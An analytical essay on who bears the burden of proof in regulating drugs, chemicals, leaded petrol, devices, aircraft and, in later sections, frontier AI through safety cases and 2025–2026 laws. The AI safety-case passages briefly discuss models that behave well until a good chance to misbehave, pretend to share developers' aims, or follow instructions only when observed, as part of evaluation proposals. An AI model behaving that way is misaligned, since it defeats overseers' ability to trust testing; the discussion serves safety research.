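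His estimate also leaves out safety. Peltzman accepted that the method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. He studied those separately and concluded that they made the law look worse. The 5–10% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the law prevents another thalidomide, which some readers may consider the main purpose of drug approval.

The most damaging criticism concerns the 25 missing drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. Researchers might have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, who might have become more cautious under any law. Better science had also made safety tests more expensive.

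Britain shared all these influences but did not require proof of a drug's effectiveness until 1971, so the researchers used it for comparison. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. After further adjustments, the researchers concluded that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase.

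Britain is an imperfect control, because it introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies developed drugs with American customers in mind. Both would make the effect of the American law look smaller than it was. So the law probably did slow the arrival of new drugs a good deal, though by less than Peltzman thought. It is harder to say how many of the missing drugs would have worked, and Mulligan (2021), in the otherwise sympathetic *Peltzman Revisited*, calls this perhaps the greatest challenge Peltzman faced. Mulligan adds a harm that Peltzman had not counted. People waiting for an approved treatment may turn to untested remedies that the FDA does not control, as some did before the COVID-19 vaccines arrived.

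None of this evidence measures what happens when the burden of proof moves to the maker, because makers had carried that burden since 1938. The 1962 law raised the standard of proof and no longer let a company sell a new drug just because the agency had not responded.

### A standard that depends on the disease

In a typical drug trial, the company must get a result so good that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of producing it. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm overall, counting the harm from both approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as lenient as the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual.

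An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), shows where the difference comes from. Montazerhodjat and Lo scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using American figures for deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, because most men with prostate cancer live with it for years. The side effects of a useless drug scored 0.07 whatever the disease. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore did about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a good drug did somewhat less harm than approving a useless one.

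The direction of this result is convincing, and follows from the same reasoning as the threshold B ÷ (B + H). The exact percentages depend on assuming that half of all drugs entering such trials work. Under that assumption, the 2015 version's figures for pancreatic cancer imply that about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked and the threshold stayed the same, about 72% of approved drugs would be useless, and doctors would struggle to tell which. The threshold should change with a better estimate of the odds that a candidate works.

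Regulators are becoming more open to such estimates. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on that guidance.

### Chemicals that were already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the American market. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that it posed an "unreasonable risk". As Sachs points out, the act required no routine assessment of risks. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were heavily exposed to it, which was difficult without data. In three decades it required tests for about 200 chemicals. Companies had to notify the agency 90 days before making a new chemical, but only about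 15% of these notices included any health or safety test results.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how heavy the agency's burden of proof was. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned nearly all products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, although asbestos was already one of the best-documented causes of cancer in industry. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give enough protection. The judges held that the agency had not properly examined the alternatives to a ban or shown that substitutes, such as those for car brakes, would be safer.

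The judges' criticism was reasonable for some of the products. The EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200–300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years. The court remarked that more than twice as many people would die in that time from swallowing toothpicks. But the ruling also affected the regulation of other chemicals. Ten years of work on asbestos had not met the standard, so the EPA had little reason to try with chemicals it knew less about, and it banned no other existing chemical under this power for more than 25 years.

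The European Union reversed much of this in 2007 with a law called REACH, whose central rule is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more data. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, providing far more information than the American law produced.

Once a company has registered a substance, however, it may sell it unless the authorities establish a risk that justifies a restriction. The company needs permission for each use only if the substance falls under one of about 60 entries on a list of especially worrying chemicals. To get permission, it must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. German government scientists who checked registrations of high-volume chemicals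 in 2018 also found that the data in about a third fell short of the requirements, yet the substances remained on sale.

Congress reformed the American law in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a new chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk before anyone may make it commercially. The agency can also order tests more easily and no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure. Existing chemicals remain on the market while the EPA reviews them in order of priority, and it still has to establish the risk before it can restrict one. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies imported, but gave some plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged that ban in court too, and in 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider parts of it, then dropped that plan within weeks. In Europe, the Commission promised in 2020 to revise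 REACH, then repeatedly missed its own deadlines for proposing the changes.

### Lead in petrol

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died after handling the compound, and its makers suspended sales.

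At a government conference in 1925, public health experts argued that the makers of leaded gasoline should have to show that its exhaust fumes were harmless. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, replied that nobody should abandon such a useful product because of opinions. He said the industry would stop if someone produced evidence of actual danger to the public. A government committee then examined about 250 men over several months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might take longer to appear and recommended further studies, but the government did not pay for them. For the next four decades the industry funded most of the research, and Kehoe directed much of it.

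Kehoe had treated the lead he found in ordinary people as natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. The EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued, arguing that the agency had not proved harm. In 1976 an appeals court ruled narrowly for the EPA. The burden of proof stayed with the agency, but the court held that it could meet that burden by showing a significant risk of harm, without proving that anyone had been hurt.

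Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by about half, and the average amount in people's blood fell by 37%. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from exhaust, or about 2.6 each. The total depends on how one converts lead in blood to IQ, and not all of the loss resulted from demanding proof of harm. A ban in 1925 would have taken time to work, and cars would have needed another fuel, such as petrol blended with alcohol, which had its own drawbacks. But an earlier limit that prevented even a tenth of the loss would have saved 82 million points.

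### Devices that resemble older devices

Since 1976, American law has given makers of medical devices two main routes to market. Makers of the riskiest new devices need full approval, normally with evidence from patients. For most other devices that need a review, the maker only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker bears the burden of proof on both routes, but the second requires proof of equivalence rather than direct proof of safety, and the older device may never have been properly tested.

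DePuy, a company owned by Johnson & Johnson, made two versions of an artificial hip called the ASR, both with the same metal cup. One version needed full approval in the United States and never received it. The FDA cleared the other in 2005 without a clinical trial because it counted as similar to older hips. DePuy recalled both in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. About one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of similar devices behind the ASR's clearance and found 95, going back more than five decades. Some were no longer used because they had failed too often.

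Recalls across many devices give broader evidence about the two routes than one bad hip does. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that could cause serious harm or death. Makers had used the similarity route for 80 of them and full approval for 21. These counts don't show which route is safer. Far more devices take the similarity route, so a device that took it may have been less likely to be recalled than a fully approved one. Fully approved devices are also riskier to begin with.

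### Cars and airliners

A car manufacturer in the United States certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and it can sell them without government approval of the design. If the regulator later suspects a dangerous defect and the company refuses a recall, the regulator has to prove its case. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must first persuade the FAA that its design meets the rules, including the target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

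The economist Ian Savage calculated that from 2000 to 2009 about 7.3 people died for every billion miles that Americans travelled in cars and light trucks, compared with 0.07 on airlines. This hundredfold gap is very weak evidence about the burden of proof, because professional pilots fly airliners under constant supervision, while anyone with a licence can drive a car when tired. In a large federal survey, investigators judged that a vehicle fault was the critical reason for only about 2% of crashes, and many of those faults were worn tyres or bad brakes, which approval of a new design would not have prevented.

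Europe is a closer comparison because its authorities approve car models before sale. Many European countries have lower road death rates than the United States, but they also have different speed limits, drink-driving laws and travel distances. The value of approval also depends on who does the checking. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own staff when it approved the 737 MAX.

### What differed besides the burden

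The laws differ in who must supply the evidence and in what happens when it is inconclusive.

| Product and law | Who must supply the evidence? | If it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | The maker | On sale, unless the FDA acted in time |
| US drugs since 1962 | The maker | Not on sale |
| Existing US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Mostly the EPA | On sale |
| Most EU chemicals under REACH | The maker | On sale once registered, unless the authorities establish a risk |
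| US leaded petrol before 1973 | Whoever wanted a limit | On sale |
| US devices by similarity | The maker, but only of similarity | Not on sale |
| US cars | The maker certifies, the regulator must prove a defect | On sale |
| US airliners | The maker | Not in service |

The regimes also differ in ways the table leaves out. A drug company can give its product to half the patients in a trial and compare the two groups, but nobody could do that with lead in the air. Regulators have different budgets, and a company that fears lawsuits may test its products even when no law requires it. Legislators tend to put the burden on makers where they already expect danger, so a strictly regulated product may cause more harm than a loosely regulated one even if the strict rule works well.

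Asbestos regulation shows that the burden of proof does not fully explain whether a restriction succeeds. The European Union's general ban took effect in 2005, two years before REACH, under older rules that required the authorities to make the case for a restriction. The American EPA had the same burden but failed to meet it. The outcomes differed because of the standard the EPA had to meet, the courts that reviewed its work, and the politics in each place.

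Isolating the effect of the burden of proof would require assigning it at random to similar products in one country and following them for decades, which nobody has done. Thalidomide in Britain and America and the two versions of the ASR hip come closest, because each pair involves nearly the same product, but both cases became famous because the product was bad. Searching for similar pairs in which the stricter rule kept out a good product would give a fairer picture.

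### 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution argue that it leads governments to restrict many harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007) by collecting cases that somebody had already called needless regulation. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, according to Hansen and Tickner's later account, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases, mostly from four works about exaggerated fears.

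A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to involve real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In many of the others, no government had regulated anything. For example, some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they feared autism, but health agencies went on recommending it.

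This is useful evidence that people who complain about needless regulation often choose poor examples, but much weaker evidence that needless regulation is rare. The definition puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm, so unsettled cases are not counted as false alarms. If half of those cases eventually prove harmless, the number of false alarms will rise from four to nearly 20. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

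Some of the classifications support the objection. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive mountain forests, but the critics they cite had claimed that it posed little or no threat to American forests in general. They also argue that nuclear power was not a false alarm, citing its high cost as well as its dangers, but cost is not a safety risk.

Only two of the four accepted cases resemble needless delay: a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and the FDA's reluctance to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs. In the other two, precaution meant doing more of something. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population quickly, with a new vaccine, against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million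 people had the injection, and some died as a result.

The method would also miss most of what Peltzman was trying to count. When a company gives up on a drug because the trials would cost too much, there is no regulation to judge as needless.

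## Does a written safety case meet the burden of proof?

A company that has to prove its product safe must explain why its test results are good enough. In several British industries, including nuclear power, rail and defence, companies do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the system is assumed to be unsafe unless the argument is convincing, so in principle a safety case follows the rule of withholding a technology until it is shown to be safe.

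### A small safety case

Adelard, a consultancy that helped to develop the method, divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the argument that links them. Suppose the new fuel valve sits near a hot pipe, with a drain underneath to carry leaked fuel away. The manufacturer's case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | Airliners, for 20 years of service |
| Top claim | Leaks from the valve start a fire at most once in 10 million flight hours |
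| Argument | A fire needs both a leak and a drain that fails to carry the fuel away |
| First supporting claim | The valve leaks at most once in 10,000 hours |
| Evidence | 30,000 hours of testing without a leak |
| Second supporting claim | The drain fails in at most one leak in 1,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 deliberate leaks, none of which reached the pipe |

The rule of three turns each clean record into an upper limit. Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 1 in 1,000 gives the top claim's figure of 1 in 10 million.

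Suppose a mechanic points out that drains clog with age, and that the testers used new ones. If half the drains on 20-year-old aircraft are blocked, half of the leaks on those aircraft will reach the pipe. That could mean a fire every 20,000 hours, 500 times the claimed rate, even though every test result was correct. The manufacturer could answer the doubt by inspecting drains on old aircraft, or limit the safety case to aircraft young enough for the tests to apply. Until it does either, it has not supported its top claim.

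### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) reports that the authorities had until then applied one set of rigid rules to every installation and sent inspectors to enforce them. An operator could obey all the rules without asking what might go wrong on its own platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators identify the hazards themselves and demonstrate that they had them under control.

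British regulations introduced in 1992 required the operator of an offshore installation to show that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk to workers from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable, or would do so. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government's safety regulator, judged each safety case, and it reviewed the new system in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted safety case, so inconclusive evidence counted against the operator.

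By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 problems that an operator had to solve before its safety case could be accepted, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. In response, operators made changes such as installing new equipment and protecting escape routes better against fire. HSE thought that knowing their cases would be probed might have affected operators as much as the probing itself, though it could not measure this.

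### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Britain's Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, for more than 30 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

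Eighteen months earlier, the Nimrod's manufacturers had finished a safety case for the aircraft. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, which quotes the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

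Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed off the case during a slide presentation. The manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230.

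Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This reversed the burden of proof, so people treated an unresolved hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a reason to ground the aircraft. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal, and the aircraft had since become older, harder to maintain and more intensively flown. Military safety cases for old aircraft tended to describe them as designed and ignore their wear, which is the same mistake as in the fuel-valve example.

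In American legal terms, the manufacturers had met a burden of production by supplying many documents, but nobody had held them to a burden of persuasion.

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were invaluable if people used them properly. He wanted short ones, written within the armed forces with the help of the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", because he thought they should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The Ministry of Defence rejected the name but kept the method. *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual for military aircraft, now uses the Nimrod case to teach common pitfalls.

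Nimrod was an extreme case of a known problem. After the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, Lord Cullen led another inquiry and heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases. One witness complained that auditors chased "paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks better paperwork would not solve the problem, because the problem starts with asking engineers to argue that a system is safe. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) sets out her objections, and she summarised them in a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes*. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to trust it too much (confirmation bias), so an engineer given that task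 will find reasons to think the system is safe. A reviewer who reads the finished argument is open to the same bias. Leveson also doubts that regulators can have enough expertise to judge a new argument for every system.

She would have analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe. The difference matters even for the fuel valve. An engineer who has to show that the drain works may run 3,000 successful tests on new drains, while one who has to explain how fuel could reach the pipe would probably think of a blocked drain quickly.

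Leveson prefers that regulators set fixed requirements based on past experience. In the same discussion, Leveson argues that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody chooses which information to give the regulator. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone has to design the process and may design one that cannot find the fault, like the warm-room test of the valve. Rules drawn from past accidents are also least helpful for a new technology, which has had few or none.

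Another safety specialist, Peter Ladkin, replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that he saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew who worked with safety cases. His impression proves little, because people rarely notice a bias they share with their colleagues. He made a stronger point when he said he knew of companies that had presented the same argument for the same equipment under a safety-case system and in civil aviation. If companies do this, abolishing safety cases might not change much.

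*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts much of the criticism but argues that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. In some methods, engineers write each serious doubt, or "defeater", next to the claim it threatens, and treat the claim as unsupported until someone has answered the doubt. The valve's manufacturer would have to write "drains may clog with age" beside its second supporting claim, where any reviewer could see that 3,000 tests on new drains did not rule this out.

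This works only if somebody thinks of the right doubt. A manufacturer that draws up its own list can fill it with doubts it knows how to answer. Tim Kelly, who helped develop the modern safety case, says that a case needs people who can build it and people who can attack its assumptions, and that the second group is too often missing (quoted in Haddon-Cave). These critics also need time and access to the data, and they should have no stake in approval. Even then, some confirmation bias will probably remain. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of it. Reviewers can't rely on calculations of how much confidence an argument deserves to correct for this bias, since NASA (2016) found little evidence that the methods give trustworthy results.

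### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

HSE tried to find out whether the new law had made oil and gas workers safer. For 13 installations whose safety cases included enough figures, it compared the estimated risk before and after the operators' planned repairs. The estimates implied four deaths a year across all 13 before the repairs and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70%.

Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. The other ten together prevented about half a death a year, or roughly one death per platform every 20 years. HSE warned that the safety-case law was probably not the only cause, because companies were also responding to the disaster itself, other new laws and commercial pressures. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the law had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the rest credited Cullen's report.

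A bigger weakness is that nobody had counted deaths. The estimates came from the safety cases, so unless the safety cases were accurate, the estimates are not evidence that they work. The 72% of surveyed workers who felt more confident that someone was managing the risks may also have been wrong, as people were about the Nimrod. The study does show that operators found things to repair, which has some value. But by the end of 1995 the industry had spent an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion on complying with the law, and some of that money might have prevented more deaths if spent in other ways.

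The accident record is no clearer. Leveson had pointed to higher offshore accident rates under safety cases. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that published North Sea data did not support this and that she had given Nimrod too much weight. If Wilkinson is right, this argument against safety cases fails, but that is not an argument for them.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, but they conclude in *Safety Cases* that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only when a system is finished. The main study of whether the method works relied on earlier literature and interviews with people who used it. Better evidence is hard to get, because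 companies seldom share their safety cases and no company will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues add that few other safety methods have been tested better, so the useful question is whether a safety case does more good than other work the same engineers could have done in that time.

### Safety cases for AI models

In 2024 several groups proposed that AI developers write safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the kinds of argument a developer could use to show that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths.

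The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. Testers, known as a red team, list ways in which the model or its users could cause one, and turn them into smaller tasks that are safe to test. Developers then train the model to do those tasks as well as it can. If it still fails, they have some evidence that it could not cause the catastrophe itself. This argument could fail because the testers may have missed a strategy, or because users may later connect the model to other software that makes it more capable. It also no longer works once a model can do the tasks.

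A developer could then argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but would not. The evidence would be that it behaved well in a wide range of tests. But an input that triggers terrible behaviour may be too rare to turn up in testing, and a model might behave well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

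For still more powerful systems, they suggest relying on AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human experts. The developer would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy, so this argument is only as strong as the previous one.

The early proposals differ widely in their standard of proof. Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period of use that the case covers as an example of an acceptable risk. A sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in 10 million per year. If the first period is a year, the second standard is about 10,000 times as strict. Both figures are illustrations, but they show that "safe enough" can mean very different things. No safety record could demonstrate that the stricter standard had been met, since by the rule of three it would take 30 million years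 of use without such an event, so the case would have to rely almost entirely on argument.

Wasil and colleagues would leave this choice to regulators. Under their "affirmative safety" proposal, a regulator sets a limit for each kind of risk. Before developing or releasing a high-risk system, the developer has to show that each risk will stay below its limit. Their example limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is one in 100,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends affirmative safety as a way to enforce such limits.

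Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour, inner workings and training, and about the company, such as its security and emergency plans. They also suggest a way to test whether a developer can understand its models' reasoning, which some of this evidence would depend on. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions only when they seem to be under observation, and mix them with honest models that give identical answers in the test. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive ones. As with other tests that use planted faults, success might not carry over to faults that arise by accident, because accidental deception might look different.

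Clymer and colleagues address confirmation bias more directly. They recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, which would put the AI system "on trial". Haddon-Cave used the same name for a single document written more sceptically, whereas theirs is a second document that presents the opposing argument. Someone whose job is to show that the model is dangerous has a reason to find the doubts that its developer missed.

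### What the AI versions leave out

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record what remains. The AI proposals mostly concern the moment of release, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the engines passed the final tests.

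In one sketch of a safety case, the top claim is that a frontier AI model does not lead to a catastrophe. To support it, the developer has to give evidence from development, release and later use about each of two dangers: that the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, and that it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For weapons, for example, the developer would first consider what the model learns from its training data. The developer cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge from so much text, so it would train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk.

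This improves on a case that relies on final tests, because a developer that finds a hazard early can still change the training data. But the critique is a little unfair to the earlier proposals. Buhl and colleagues mention that some industries write the case before they build the system, and use release only as their main example. Feakins and colleagues also object to the recommendation of risk cases, partly because the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But the ministry rejected them as a replacement for the safety case, while Clymer and colleagues propose them as an opposing document, so the rejection is weak evidence against their proposal.

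Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in older industries, and that this justification fails if the AI versions drop the older methods. But Habli, who co-wrote this critique, had already concluded with Alexander and Hawkins that there was little evidence for the older methods either. An AI developer that copied the older methods faithfully would search for hazards more thoroughly, which is a good reason to copy them, but it could not cite a proven record of preventing accidents.

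Copying the method also would not settle who decides when the remaining risk is small enough. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators and users should help set the limit, but in their example a "risk owner", presumably the developer, chooses whether to accept the remaining risk. If so, the developer would be judging its own case. A North Sea operator also decides how much risk to leave, but it cannot start production until HSE accepts its case.

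## Who bears the burden of proof for frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, US law allows a company to release a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) without getting approval or persuading anyone that it is safe. In practice, though, release depends partly on federal officials, who in June restricted new models from two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

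### State laws that ask for a plan

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and publish reports on their models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

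Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to National Law Review. Every three months, large developers send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Private citizens cannot sue a developer for breaking the law, according to National Law Review.

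In American legal terms, SB 53 gives developers a burden of production without a burden of persuasion. They have to publish evidence, but nobody has to find it convincing before the model is released. They also choose their own standard of proof, and a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. If one developer promises to release a model only after outside testers have examined it for a month, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both skip the outside tests, only the first has clearly broken the law.

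The first alleged violation of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to follow its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the accusation was especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it.

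*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose information that officials can check and lawmakers can use in later laws. The report accepts that California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. Until it has them, the state will mostly have to trust what developers tell it.

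SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than SB 53 and would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations will carry penalties of up to $3 million.

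### Europe's acceptable risks

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. It set August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

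Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if each systemic risk is acceptable by those criteria. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

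A developer that signs the code agrees to withhold a model by default, but it writes the test and makes the first judgment itself. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to act against a model that people may already be using. REACH, the European law on chemicals, similarly shifts the burden back to the authorities.

### What developers require of themselves

California, New York and Europe all rely on standards that developers write. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model with a "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation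 to the company's leadership, which decides.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also uses capability thresholds. Once a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case and makes the model generally available only if an internal governance body judges the case adequate.

Anthropic used to promise not to train or release a model without safeguards that kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. In February 2026 it replaced much of that promise with public safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. One reason it gave was that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly,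 and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Under the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, the burden of proof shifts at a capability threshold. A model below the threshold can be released with ordinary checks, but for a model above it, someone in the company has to show that the safeguards are good enough. If a test is too weak to detect a dangerous capability, the company therefore does not have to meet the stricter requirement. In all three companies, the people who judge the evidence work for the organisation that wants to release the model, and they can rewrite the policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but does not stop it from lowering its standard.

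### Voluntary testing in Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked officials to design a voluntary testing system. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using a classified test of their skill at cyberattacks. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

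Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in July.

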